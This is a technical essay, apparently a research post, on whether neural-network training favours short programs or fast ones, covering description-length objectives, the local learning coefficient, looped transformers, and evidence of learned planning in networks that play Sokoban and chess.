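Lempel-Ziv complexity describes a function's list of outputs, not the network that computes them. A network could produce very regular outputs by a long method. To find out whether training favours short methods, researchers can start with a network that already contains one and see whether training preserves it.

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with a recurrent network for each of six artificial languages that predicted the next symbol with exactly the right probabilities. The languages included one in which every string is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, one of correctly matched brackets of two types, and a small fragment of English. They then trained each network further under different objectives.

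The minimum description length (MDL) objective adds two lengths:

bits to describe the network + bits to describe the data with the network's help.

The second term is the usual training loss, measured in bits. For the first term, they wrote down the network's units and connections and stored every weight as a fraction. A weight of 1/10 takes few bits, while the smaller weight 0.02234 takes more because it equals 1,117/50,000. The more common penalties depend only on the size of the weights. L1 adds up their absolute values, and L2 adds up their squares.

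The MDL objective has no gradient, so Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that score well. The table shows the size of the resulting networks and, in brackets, how far their test loss was above the best possible.

| Language | Perfect network | MDL | L2 | No penalty, but a size limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs of a's and b's | 139 bits | 139 bits (0.1%) | 600 bits (11.4%) | 430 bits (13.0%) |
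| Two types of bracket | 579 bits | 327 bits (2.0%) | 2,248 bits (21.3%) | 1,757 bits (12.5%) |
| Fragment of English | 870 bits | 414 bits (2.0%) | 1,330 bits (21.0%) | 2,625 bits (39.4%) |

MDL kept the perfect network for the first language and found much shorter but slightly less accurate ones for the other two. L2 and the search without a penalty made the networks longer and less accurate. L1 also made them longer, and its test losses were 0.1% to 16.1% above the best possible across the six languages.

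Gradient descent also moved away from the short solutions. In the three languages where Abudy and colleagues could use it, the networks became roughly 20 to 40 times as long. Some of this growth comes from the way they count bits. A small step from 0.1 to 0.10003 replaces a short fraction with a long one, even if the network's behaviour hardly changes, and gradient descent almost never lands on a short one. The test losses don't depend on how bits are counted. They rose by at most 0.2 percentage points without a penalty, but by up to about 4 points with an L1 or L2 penalty on weight size.

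These results count against the idea that ordinary training prefers short programs in the literal sense. They do not show that a preference for short programs would work in large networks, because nobody ran the MDL objective with gradient descent, and the perfect networks were tiny and partly built by hand.

Small weights are a poor substitute for a short description because, as Abudy and colleagues point out, a network could in principle store an entire text in the digits of one very small weight. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) nevertheless argues that minimizing the weight norm is a strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. However, its result concerns the smallest possible norm, which training may not reach.

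### Counting only the digits that matter

A code based on volume avoids both problems by recording each weight only as precisely as the network's behaviour requires. Suppose a weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If any value within a particular quarter of that range works, the weight takes 2 bits. If it has to fall within a particular millionth of the range, it takes about 20. Moving a weight slightly away from 1/10 then takes no extra bits unless the behaviour changes. A weight whose digits encode a whole text needs an enormous number of bits, however small the weight is, because changing almost any digit would corrupt the text.

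For a whole network, the length of this code is −log₂ of the volume of settings that behave in nearly the same way. Scherlis and Belrose estimated this volume for Pythia 31M, a small language model. The probability that randomly initialized weights would give nearly the same predictions as the trained model is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per parameter. A plain file with 16 bits per parameter would be less than half as long, so the figure is a poor estimate of the shortest description. Their method tends to underestimate the volume, and training may also have moved the weights to values that random initialization seldom produces.

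Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute figure. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks that overfitted their training data had smaller volumes than networks that generalized well. A language model's volume also shrank during training, as expected if the model was taking in information.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes how quickly such a volume shrinks as the permitted error gets smaller. Leaving out slower-changing factors, the volume of nearby settings that raise the loss by less than ε is proportional to

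ε^λ.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If a network has two weights and its loss rises with the square of each weight's error, the acceptable settings fill a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect, they fill a strip with an area proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. In general, λ is half the number of weights when every weight matters independently, and lower when some are redundant. Each time ε halves, the description needs λ more bits.

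The coefficient also determines how much weight a Bayesian learner gives each solution. The weight of a region that fits the data perfectly falls as n^(−λ), where n is the number of training examples. If two solutions fit equally well and have coefficients of 10 and 12, then after a million examples the one with the lower coefficient has 10^12 times the weight of the other. With less data, a slightly inaccurate solution may even outweigh an accurate one if its λ is much lower.

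Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved that there is a code about λ log n longer than one that uses the true distribution of the data. They also tested the link between λ and compression in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, by rounding the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Over long stretches of training, the precision a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated λ. The coefficient therefore seems to track description length in transformers, if length means the number of bits needed to specify the weights given the architecture. However, nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, and the estimates depend on the estimation method's settings.

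### Can the coefficient tell two programs apart?

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, λ can differ between two programs that compute the same function. Murfet and Troiani (2025) show this for simple computers in *Programs as Singularities*. They take a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that carries out another machine's instructions from a tape, and add a small chance that it misreads each instruction. The effect of a misreading depends on how the program works, so two programs with the same outputs can tolerate different errors, and a Bayesian learner would then prefer one of them.

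One of their examples is a program that checks whether a string contains the letter A. There are 30 ways to alter an entry in its code. When the program runs for two steps on short strings, 24 of these alterations don't affect the answer if made alone. Two further combinations of changes cancel out to a first approximation, so small errors clearly matter in only four directions.

Unused code lowers λ, so λ is related to program length but not the same as it. By Murfet and Troiani's bound, a program with 1,500 error directions has a λ of at most 375 if no single error changes the output. A program with only 1,000 directions has a λ of 500 if every error matters independently. The longer program would then be preferred, because it has less that must be exactly right.

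The coefficient λ has no direct connection with running time. Murfet and Troiani run every program for the same fixed number of steps, which they acknowledge as a limitation. In their formulas, repeating an instruction adds slightly to its description length but leaves λ unchanged. If a program reads an instruction a thousand times and a mistake on any reading would spoil the answer, the instruction can tolerate only about a thousandth as much noise, so describing it takes about 10 more bits. This added length is logarithmic, much like the time term in Levin's Kt, but it applies only to the instructions that the program repeats.

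In the maze of 10,000 squares, every row of the full table matters for some pair of position and target, so the table should have a far higher λ than the planner. The comparison between the planner and the arrow program is much closer, because the map and the arrows record the same passages. Any preference would depend on the two short routines that use this information and on how easily a particular architecture can express them. Nobody has calculated λ for such a pair of programs in a neural network.

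### Is deep learning a search for programs?

Zach Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) proposes more broadly that deep learning is a practical form of program synthesis, the search for a program that fits the data, and that it favours simple programs built from reusable parts. It would then reach results similar to those of Solomonoff's ideal method without testing every program. Furman says many researchers already hold some form of this hypothesis.

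The clearest example is a small transformer that learns to add two numbers modulo 113, where the count starts again at zero after 112. Training uses about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorizes the training pairs, which would take a table of about 26,000 bits, and does no better than chance on the others. Long after it has fitted the training data, its accuracy on new pairs jumps to nearly 100%. By then the network represents each number as a position on a circle and adds numbers by adding angles. Both solutions fit the training data, but in this case weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, favoured the second.

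Furman also cites Zhang and colleagues (2017), who found that an image classifier that does well on new photographs can also learn completely random labels for its training images, though it then fails on new ones. This makes sense if training favours simple programs, because no simple program produces random labels and the network has to store them. A bias towards simple functions would explain the same result, whatever program the network used.

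Furman identifies two gaps in the hypothesis. First, programs are discrete, but a network's weights can change smoothly from one program to another, and nobody has defined when one becomes the other. Second, it is unclear how gradient descent, which uses only local information, could favour simple programs or find them so quickly, when known approximations to Solomonoff's method take exponential time. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about an eventual theory, but they agree that no unified framework yet explains why deep learning works.

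Some short programs are nearly impossible for gradient descent to find. A commenter on Furman's post gave the example of parity functions, which compute whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Specifying which 10 bits out of 100 are relevant takes only 44 bits. But the time a network needs to learn a parity function of k bits out of n grows roughly as n^k, which is 10^20 in this case. The same commenter recalled an experiment in which a network had to learn the parity of several simple image classifications. Learning stalled at about four classifications, but the network could manage up to twenty when it was also given the correct answer to each one during training.

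Furman gave the stronger example of a secure pseudorandom function, which has a short program but outputs that look like noise. If gradient descent could learn it in a reasonable time, the function would not be secure. A Bayesian learner that considered every setting of the weights would find it, given unlimited time. Its outputs would also count as complex under Lempel-Ziv compression because they contain few repeated patterns. The "simple" functions in Mingard and colleagues' experiment are therefore those with visible regularities, which are only some of the functions that have short programs.

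### From a simple function to the method behind it

Another commenter objected that Furman's evidence concerns simple functions, not short programs. All networks with the same architecture have the same number of parameters, and a lookup table and an algorithm for modular addition generalize equally well if they compute the same function. Furman replied that a layer he called the effective program lies between the parameters and the function. Some neurons never activate and some connections are redundant, so a large network may carry out a much smaller computation. Gradient descent acts on that computation, and two networks with identical outputs can change differently as training continues.

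This reply gives a reason why training might distinguish a planner from stored rules, but not which one training would favour. As in the maze, either may produce a simple function. Even an exact value of λ would show only how much of a network has to be right, not whether that part compares plans.

Researchers know how the modular addition network computes its answer. In its last step, it scores each of the 113 possible answers by how well that answer matches the sum of the two angles, and the correct answer scores highest. We could describe this as a search over 113 candidates or as one formula that the network evaluates 113 times in parallel. Researchers found this step by tracing sines and cosines through the network's weights, and they could not have found it by measuring the complexity of modular addition.

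## When does a network pay again for repeating a step?

A search program can be short because it repeats a few instructions many times. In the maze of 10,000 squares, the program for breadth-first search is 1,600 bits long, yet it may need 2,000 rounds to reach the target. A computer stores the instructions for one round and jumps back to them each time. A neural network can save space in the same way only if it can reuse the same weights.

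A recurrent network can repeat a step without storing another copy of its weights, because it feeds its results back into the same layers. In an ordinary layered network, data pass through each layer once, so a step repeated five times in a row needs a copy in each of five layers. Suppose, for illustration, that one round of the maze search takes 1,000 weights. A recurrent network then needs 1,000 weights for all 2,000 rounds of the search, while a layered network that runs one round per layer needs 2 million.

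A standard transformer falls between the two. Each layer applies the same weights to all tokens, the small units that make up its input. If each square of the maze is a token, one layer can extend the search at all 10,000 squares with one copy of the step. But the layer processes all the squares in parallel, so the next round has to happen in the next layer, which has its own weights and needs its own copy of the step.

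Copies also make a repeated step harder to learn. Gradient descent adjusts each layer's weights separately, so improving the copy in layer 5 doesn't improve the copy in layer 6. A looped network runs one block of layers repeatedly, so each adjustment to that block changes every round.

### With loops, small weights mean short programs

In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Tiberiu Musat works out how small the weights of a looped transformer can be. The weights have constant precision, which means that each is a multiple of some smallest step δ and none exceeds a fixed maximum. The transformer runs the same block until it halts, and gains one more token of working space after each round. Its size is

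the sum of |weight|^p over all weights, divided by δ^p,

where p is at least 1 (weight decay corresponds to p = 2). If every non-zero weight is δ or −δ, this is just the number of non-zero weights. Musat proves that for any function f that some program computes on all inputs, the smallest size of a network that computes f approaches

K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) increases. If K is 1,000,000 bits, its logarithm is about 20 and the formula gives about 50,000.

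The first half of the proof turns a network into a program. Neurons with no non-zero incoming weights can be removed, so a network with N non-zero weights needs at most about N neurons. A program can list the position of each non-zero weight in about log₂ N bits, and all other details add only a fixed multiple of N bits. Adding a fixed-length simulator to run the network gives a program for f of roughly N log₂ N bits. No program for f is shorter than K(f), so N cannot be much smaller than K(f)/log₂ K(f).

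The second half turns a program into a network. It writes the program into a square grid of weights, each either 0 or δ. The positions of the δs encode the program, and for very long programs of n bits, each non-zero weight can carry nearly log₂ n bits. Two counters, one for rows and one for columns, step through the grid and read one position per round. Once the program is in the working space, another set of weights, the interpreter, runs it. The interpreter has a fixed size and reuses its weights for every step, so the network is no larger if the program runs for 2^1000 steps than if it stops after ten.

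The formula is accurate only for extremely long programs. With the grid Musat chooses, a program of a million bits takes about 375,000 non-zero weights, over seven times what the formula gives. Even at a trillion bits, the grid takes about twice as many as the formula gives. A different grid could need fewer non-zero weights at these lengths.

Musat also shows that weight decay of the right strength makes the best possible network compress data about as well as the best program under Solomonoff's prior. The right strength is about log₂ of the total description length, or roughly 20 bits per unit of size when that total is a million bits. The result applies only to the global optimum, not to the solutions that training reaches.

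It also doesn't follow that most looped networks with small weights compute simple functions. Musat considers networks with independently drawn random weights as their size grows without limit. If the expected number of non-zero weights also grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If that number stays finite, almost no network ever outputs anything. The volume hypothesis, which has some support in small networks without loops, therefore has no simple counterpart for looped networks. Musat leaves open whether random networks with a growing number of non-zero weights could still favour short programs in some other way.

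### Without loops, a related measure counts gates

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates the weights of residual networks to the size of a circuit. In a residual network, each layer has its own weights and adds its output to what it received. The functions take real numbers from a bounded region, so a circuit that works on binary digits can only approximate them. Let C(f, ε) be the smallest number of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes f with an error of at most ε. The norm ‖f‖ in M^γ is the smallest number for which

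C(f, ε) ≤ (‖f‖/ε)^γ

at every ε. The exponent γ sets how fast the circuit grows as the error shrinks. If γ is 3, for example, halving the error may take eight times as many gates.

For networks, Jacot uses a measure R instead of the plain weight norm. R is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, with a weight counted more heavily if it carries large signals or if the output is sensitive to it. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a network can be pruned to R²/ε² connections while changing its output by at most ε. If R is 10 and the permitted error is 0.01, about a million connections are enough, however many the network had at first. To turn a circuit into a network, Jacot replaces each AND gate with a minimum and each OR gate with a maximum.

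The theorem combines the two directions. For every ω greater than 1 and every small η greater than 0,

‖f‖ in M^(2ω+η) + ‖f‖ in C^(1/ω) ≲ ‖f‖ in R^ω ≲ ‖f‖ in M*^(ω−η) + ‖f‖ in C^(1/(ω−η)).

The middle term is the smallest number r for which networks of any depth and width can reach every error ε with R at most r^ω·ε^(1−ω). The terms with C measure how abruptly f changes when its input changes slightly. The symbol ≲ leaves out constants that depend on ω, η and the numbers of inputs and outputs.

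The asterisk marks two differences on the right-hand side. The right-hand side uses the worst-case error over all inputs, whereas the left uses the average. It also gives more weight to deep circuits, so 100 equal layers count ten times as much as the same number of gates in a single layer. Jacot thinks both differences are probably artefacts of the current proof or of the way it defines R.

The gap between the exponents 2ω and ω is larger. Turning a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates. If the smallest circuit for a task has 1,000 gates, minimizing R guarantees only a circuit of about a million gates, again ignoring constants. Jacot also leaves for later work whether gradient descent minimizes R at all. It might, because when γ exceeds 2, a sum of functions with small circuits also has a fairly small circuit. This is a form of convexity, which often makes optimization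 easier.

### An inference about search

Together, the two theorems suggest that a preference for small weights penalizes extra computation in a network without loops but not extra running time in a looped one. The smallest norm in a looped network depends on a program's length, whereas the nearest equivalent in a network without loops depends on the number of gates, and each repetition of a step needs new gates. This is an inference from results about different measures and different architectures, and neither paper applies its result to learned search. Jacot comes close, remarking that fitting data with the smallest circuit is worse than fitting it with the shortest program mainly when the program runs for much longer than its own length, as search programs often do.

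The four programs for the maze of 10,000 squares show how large the difference could be. The second column below gives each program's length divided by its logarithm, following the leading term in Musat's construction. The third repeats the earlier estimates of circuit size.

| Program | With loops: length ÷ log₂(length) | Without loops: gates |
|---|---|---|
| Map with breadth-first search | 1,300 | 50 million |
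| Arrows | 1,250 | 50,000 |
| Signposts | 24,000 | 500,000 |
| Full table | 7.3 million | 200 million |

The search program is about 4% larger than the arrow program with loops and 1,000 times larger without them. The figures with loops are useful only for comparison, because these programs are far too short for Musat's formula to be accurate.

Jacot's theorem is too loose to rule out search even here. The square of 50,000 is 2.5 billion, so a network with the smallest possible R could still correspond to the 50-million-gate search circuit. We can infer which program the effect favors, but nobody has proved that it is strong enough to decide between two such programs.

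### Describing a transformer in bits

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, found a similar role for weight sharing when they counted bits directly. They wanted a minimum description length objective for transformers, like the one Abudy and colleagues used for small recurrent networks. They proved that there are such objectives for which the lowest achievable description length comes within a constant of the best program's as the transformer's resources grow.

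Their construction makes a transformer imitate a Turing machine. The program z sits in learned tokens placed before the input, the layers carry out the machine's steps, and the number of layers grows with the number of steps allowed, R_t. The space for the program and its working memory is R_s. If all layers share their weights, and the weights take only a few distinct values, a simple code describes the transformer in about

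|z| + log R_s

bits, where |z| is the program's length. The number of steps doesn't appear. The bound gets worse as features of the code are removed, and when the layers no longer share weights, it gains a term proportional to R_t. A program that runs ten times as long then adds ten times as much to this term.

These are upper bounds, and a more efficient code could use fewer bits by recording that a layer is identical to the one before. Ordinary weight decay, however, penalizes every copy in full.

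Shaw and colleagues then tested one of their objectives on the parity of whole strings of 0s and 1s. The objective, which gradient descent can optimize, rewards weights that cluster around a few values. They trained transformers from random weights, and also wrote a solution by hand and compiled it into a transformer.

| Starting weights and objective | Bits to describe the network | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
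|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ordinary training | Not applicable | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random, description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Written by hand, description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective gave the handwritten solution a far better score, but training from random weights never found it. In a simpler test, where a small network only had to copy its input, the separate clusters of weights merged into one, which made the network's description longer. An objective can therefore strongly favour a short program that gradient descent fails to reach. Experiments by Abudy and colleagues add a complementary result: ordinary training that started from a short solution moved away from it.

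### Does either prior apply to a circuit of fixed size?

A critic of Hubinger objected that Solomonoff's prior, speed priors and priors over circuit size are all irrelevant to neural networks. The critic argued that deep learning adjusts the parameters of one arithmetic circuit, whose structure, size and running time stay the same, rather than searching over programs or circuits of different lengths, so researchers should rely on experiments that test how real networks generalize. Hubinger replied that the formalism is easy to adapt to fixed-size algorithms and that he usually uses it that way. The critic doubted this and asked for an example.

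The objection is right that training never compares a small circuit with a large one. But Furman's idea of an effective program suggests that training could still favour a small computation inside a large network. Jacot's pruning argument and the first half of Musat's proof both depend on this difference between the size of a network and the size of the computation inside it.

The objection is stronger for running time. As Vendrov pointed out, a network gains nothing by leaving layers or other computation unused. There is no penalty for each step or each doubling of time, so the constraint is closer to a hard cap on running time.

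The cap also limits depth more than total work. Breadth-first search with one round per layer would need 2,000 layers for the longest routes in the maze, but a search that does more in parallel could need far fewer layers.

### Searching a long path in a few layers

A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't find paths in mazes of every size in a single pass. Such transformers can compute only what fixed-depth threshold circuits can compute, where a threshold gate switches on when enough of its inputs are on. Researchers commonly conjecture that these circuits cannot determine whether two points in a network of links are connected (*Let Me Think!*, 2025). *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that transformers remain limited to what these circuits can compute even if their width grows polynomially with input length. If numerical precision stays constant,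 they are limited to a weaker class of circuits that lack threshold gates.

These limits concern inputs of unlimited size. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated what a given number of layers can do with bounded inputs. Their method doubles the path length covered in each round. The transformer first records every pair of points with a direct link. If a path of at most four steps leads from A to B and another from B to C, a path of at most eight leads from A to C. The transformer checks all possible midpoints B at once and records the result for every pair. Eleven doublings cover 2,048 steps, enough for a route of 2,000.

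Checking the midpoints and recording the result takes two layers. With 18 further layers for setting up and reading the answer, a network of links with n points needs

18 + 2 × log₂ n layers,

with the logarithm rounded up. A transformer with 32 layers can handle 128 points, and one with 80 layers can handle about 2.1 billion. The maze of 10,000 squares needs 46.

The doubling method reduces depth but does much more work in total. For n points, the construction uses n³ blank tokens as working space, one for every combination of start, midpoint and end. It needs about 2 million tokens for 128 points and a trillion for the maze, so a real transformer would run out of space long before it ran out of layers. A cap on depth therefore permits this kind of search, but a preference for small circuits strongly disfavors it.

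Stored rules can also use doubling, with much less computation. In each round, every square in the arrow program replaces its arrow with the arrow held by the square it points to, so the arrows span two steps after one round, four after two and eight after three. Eleven rounds of 10,000 replacements cover a chain of 2,000 arrows. Limited depth therefore gives search no advantage over following arrows in this maze.

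Doubling also reduces the number of copies of a repeated step that a network without loops must store. The looped version of Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer stores 20 layers and repeats two of them as often as the input requires. For the maze, an ordinary transformer would store 46 layers, including 14 copies of the repeated pair. A step-by-step search would need 2,000 copies of its round. If the number of weights is the only concern, a network can therefore avoid most of the copying by searching in parallel.

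Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how depth and width affect a transformer's ability to track a series of rearrangements of five objects, a task in which every step depends on the one before. According to the trend in their results, adding about five layers doubled the length of series that a transformer could follow. Doubling its width added only about seven steps.

### Training near the depth limit

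A network with enough layers for a search may still learn something else. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a simplified transformer in which each layer can triple the distance covered. With L layers, it can identify all connected pairs if each pair is joined by a path of at most 3^L steps. They proved that this limit is exact when no weight is negative.

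They then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random networks of 20 points. The transformers were almost perfect on new random networks, but got nearly every case wrong when the points formed two separate chains of ten. The longest path in such a chain has nine steps, the most that two layers of the simplified transformer can cover. The transformers had learned to rely on the number of links at each point, because two points with many links are usually connected in a random network.

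Ye and colleagues trace this to the training data. Examples with paths within the limit strengthen the general method and weaken the shortcut, but examples beyond the limit strengthen the shortcut. When they removed the examples beyond the limit, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the exact method. A limit on depth can therefore prevent long searches and also push training towards heuristics, even on problems that the network has enough layers to solve.

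*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes a similar sensitivity in transformers trained to choose the next step on a path through a graph. Small transformers trained on carefully balanced examples learned to search almost perfectly, by merging sets of reachable points from one layer to the next. A model trained on problems that required looking up to 12 steps ahead could also solve those that required 13 or 14, but no more. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters did not solve the problem.

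Proofs about learning so far cover fairly simple cases. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that two layers are enough for depth-first search, which follows one branch until it has to turn back, if the transformer writes down each point it visits. They also proved that gradient-based training finds this solution when the training examples are suitably chosen, and that it works on new networks of links. With k layers, where k is at least 3, a transformer can look

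1 + 2^(k−3)

steps ahead before it chooses a branch. Fourteen layers are enough to look 2,049 steps ahead. Ma and Sojoudi proved that weights with this longer look-ahead exist, but their proof about training covers only the two-layer version.

### What one more loop is worth

Loops let a network repeat a step without storing another copy of it, and some recent language models use them. Two of these, Huginn and Ouro, have up to about 3 billion parameters and often match much larger ordinary models. But each pass through the loop takes as much computation as a pass through new layers of the same size. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) measured how much of the benefit of new layers a repeated block provides.

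They trained 116 models that all run 20 layers for each token. In the looped models, the first two and last two layers run once, while a block in the middle runs two, four or eight times. More repetitions mean a smaller block, so the amount of computation stays nearly the same while the number of different weights falls. They then fitted a formula in which a model has an effective size of

N_once + r^φ × N_rec,

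where N_once counts the parameters used once, N_rec counts those in the repeated block, and r is the number of repetitions. If φ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new ones. If it were 0, repetition would add nothing.

The best estimate was φ = 0.46, which makes running a block four times equivalent to having about 1.9 different blocks, and running it eight times equivalent to about 2.6. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four repetitions predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. So for predicting text, a network usually gains more from using a different step in each layer than from repeating the same one. This counts against the idea that a few short procedures, run many times, could account for most of what a language model does.

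Repetition may help more on some tasks than averages over all text suggest. Schwethelm and colleagues report that in earlier comparisons with equal computation, looped models did worse on overall prediction and on tests of stored knowledge, but matched or beat ordinary models on reasoning tests. Facts need weights of their own, whereas a reasoning step may be useful several times in a row. That step could be part of a search or a rule like following an arrow, and test scores don't show which.

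The value of a loop also depends on how engineers build and train it. They often save computation by calculating gradients only for the last few repetitions, which lowers φ to 0.38. Adding several parallel channels that carry information between repetitions raises it to 0.65. At that value, eight repetitions are worth nearly four different blocks but take as much computation as eight. Engineers can also start from an already trained model, and *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) covers loops in such models.

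## What has been found inside trained networks?

To find out whether a network searches, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. They can't tell from good play alone, because two networks, like the maze programs, can make the same moves by different methods.

### Signs of a plan

The most direct evidence is a plan that researchers can read from the activations and then change. They usually read it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something, such as a later move, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, add that a model's later outputs can be predictable without a plan. For example, a probe could easily predict the later outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Researchers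 therefore also alter the activations and check whether the behaviour changes to match the altered plan.

Other evidence comes from changing the problem or the computing time available. A network that works out its moves step by step should do better with extra computing steps before it acts, while one that looks up stored moves gains nothing from them. A step-by-step method should also work on somewhat larger problems than those in training. If the same weights produce plans for many different goals, the network has a general method rather than separate rules for each goal.

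But a program can pass all these tests without searching. The arrow program from the maze of 10,000 squares passes them but never compares two routes. Redirecting an arrow changes the robot's route, and the program needs more steps for distant targets, works in larger mazes once it has their arrows, and accepts any target. To establish explicit search, researchers also have to find at least two candidates in the activations and show that the network chooses between them by some kind of score.

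### Two routes in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that plays the game well. For each move, the network runs its three layers three times and keeps their activations for the next move. It learns by trial and error, without a built-in planner or model of the game, but it rivals systems that have both.

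Bush and colleagues trained a network of this kind and looked for plans in it. For each square, their probes predicted whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Other probes did the same for the player's steps. When drawn on the board as arrows, the predicted directions formed routes from boxes to targets.

They then designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a longer one. They added the probes' directions to the activations to try to make the network take the longer route and still finish the level. This worked in 90% to 99% of attempts for the player's own path, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random directions of similar size. For the path of a box, it worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions.

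The network also uses extra time. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for the first five moves, the plan in the activations became steadily more accurate. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, although the gain shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. The benefit did not depend on how many positions A* would have to examine, so the network probably uses a different method.

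These results show that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it also evaluates them was weaker at that stage: only examples in which an early plan ran into an obstacle and a longer one replaced it.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. Its hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that covers the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will later leave that square in a certain direction, or in one of several. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous move lowered the network's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

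The network builds routes from both ends, starting short segments at the boxes and the targets and extending them one square at a time, straight ahead where it can. When a segment reaches a wall, the value there turns negative. The negative value spreads back along the segment and erases it, which lets another route grow. In one level, the researchers forced the values at a wall to be positive, and the network drew a route straight through it.

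One experiment tested whether the network compares plans, using a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes appeared in the activations at first. Channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, so the route with slightly higher activations soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes remained. The network therefore generates at least two candidate plans and keeps the one with the stronger activations, which meets the definition of explicit search.

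The comparison is crude, though. Taufeeque and colleagues planted two unfinished routes in the activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, but when that route was three squares short instead of two, it chose the shorter one. It seems to favour whichever route connects first, with higher activations deciding a tie. In normal play, the shorter route usually connects first because all routes grow at about the same speed.

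We could therefore describe the process as a competition between local rules, in which no part of the network adds up the cost of a whole route. Taufeeque and colleagues do regard the network as a mesa-optimizer, the 2019 paper's term for a learned system that itself optimizes for an objective. It's debatable whether the strength of a route counts as the explicit objective the term requires.

The method also works on boards somewhat larger than the 10 by 10 squares used in training. The original output layer fits only the training size, so the researchers replaced it with a small classifier that predicts the next move from the activations. On a zigzag level, the network succeeded up to 15 by 15 and failed on anything larger, because the activations that represent a route fade as the route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels of up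 to 25 by 25. The same weights also work for any arrangement of boxes and targets. But the goal is always to put boxes on targets, so this isn't evidence that the network could plan for a different kind of goal.

The main result doesn't separate simplicity priors from speed priors, because a simplicity prior and a mild speed prior would both have predicted something like it. The network reuses its weights on every square and in every round, so a rule for extending a route needs few weights. A heavy penalty on each step of computation would have favoured more direct rules, but the network had no such penalty, and its 900,000 training levels were far too varied for a lookup table to cover. Sokoban also resembles the randomly changing mazes where Vendrov expected search to be worthwhile.

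The network's duplicate channels suggest that time matters. It has 20 channels for box movement, although four directions and two time horizons would seem to need only eight. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute part of this redundancy to speed. Information travels only one square per layer, so duplicate channels in several layers let a route grow by several squares per move. A preference for short programs does not by itself explain the duplicates, but they help a network that has only nine layers of computation before each move.

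The parts of this search also developed easily during training. The inhibition between directions appeared within the first 1% of training, and the same structures appeared in four other training runs. Reachability may be less of a problem in Sokoban, because even a short route that stops at walls helps with easy levels.

The architecture probably helped too, because each layer is a grid that matches the board and each unit receives signals mainly from its neighbours, which is convenient for growing routes. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban-playing network with a layered image-recognition architecture and no loops, so planning may not require loops. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other architectures and games could lead to different algorithms.

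### How strong is chess without a search program?

Chess is a test of what a network can do with a fixed number of layers. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This gave 15.3 billion estimates, each taking up to 50 milliseconds of search. They then trained transformers to predict the estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters and 16 layers.

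The largest model reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only about 1% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so memorization can't explain this result.

The model's results seem to support Rohin Shah's view that enough heuristics can replace search. But Ruoss and colleagues did not examine the model's internal computation, so it might have learned to do some search itself. The model also relies on an ordinary program to compare moves. The program uses the model to score each legal move separately, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest score. In the narrow sense, this is already a search, though it looks only one move ahead.

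The same study shows how much such comparisons help other systems. AlphaZero and the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero each have a policy output, which gives a move directly, and a value output, which evaluates a position. A program that plays with the value output alone has to evaluate the position after each legal move. The table gives ratings from a tournament between the systems, with the share of puzzles solved in brackets.

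| System | Names a move directly | Scores every legal move | Tree search, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 (56.1%) | 1,992 (82.0%) | 2,470 (95.6%) |
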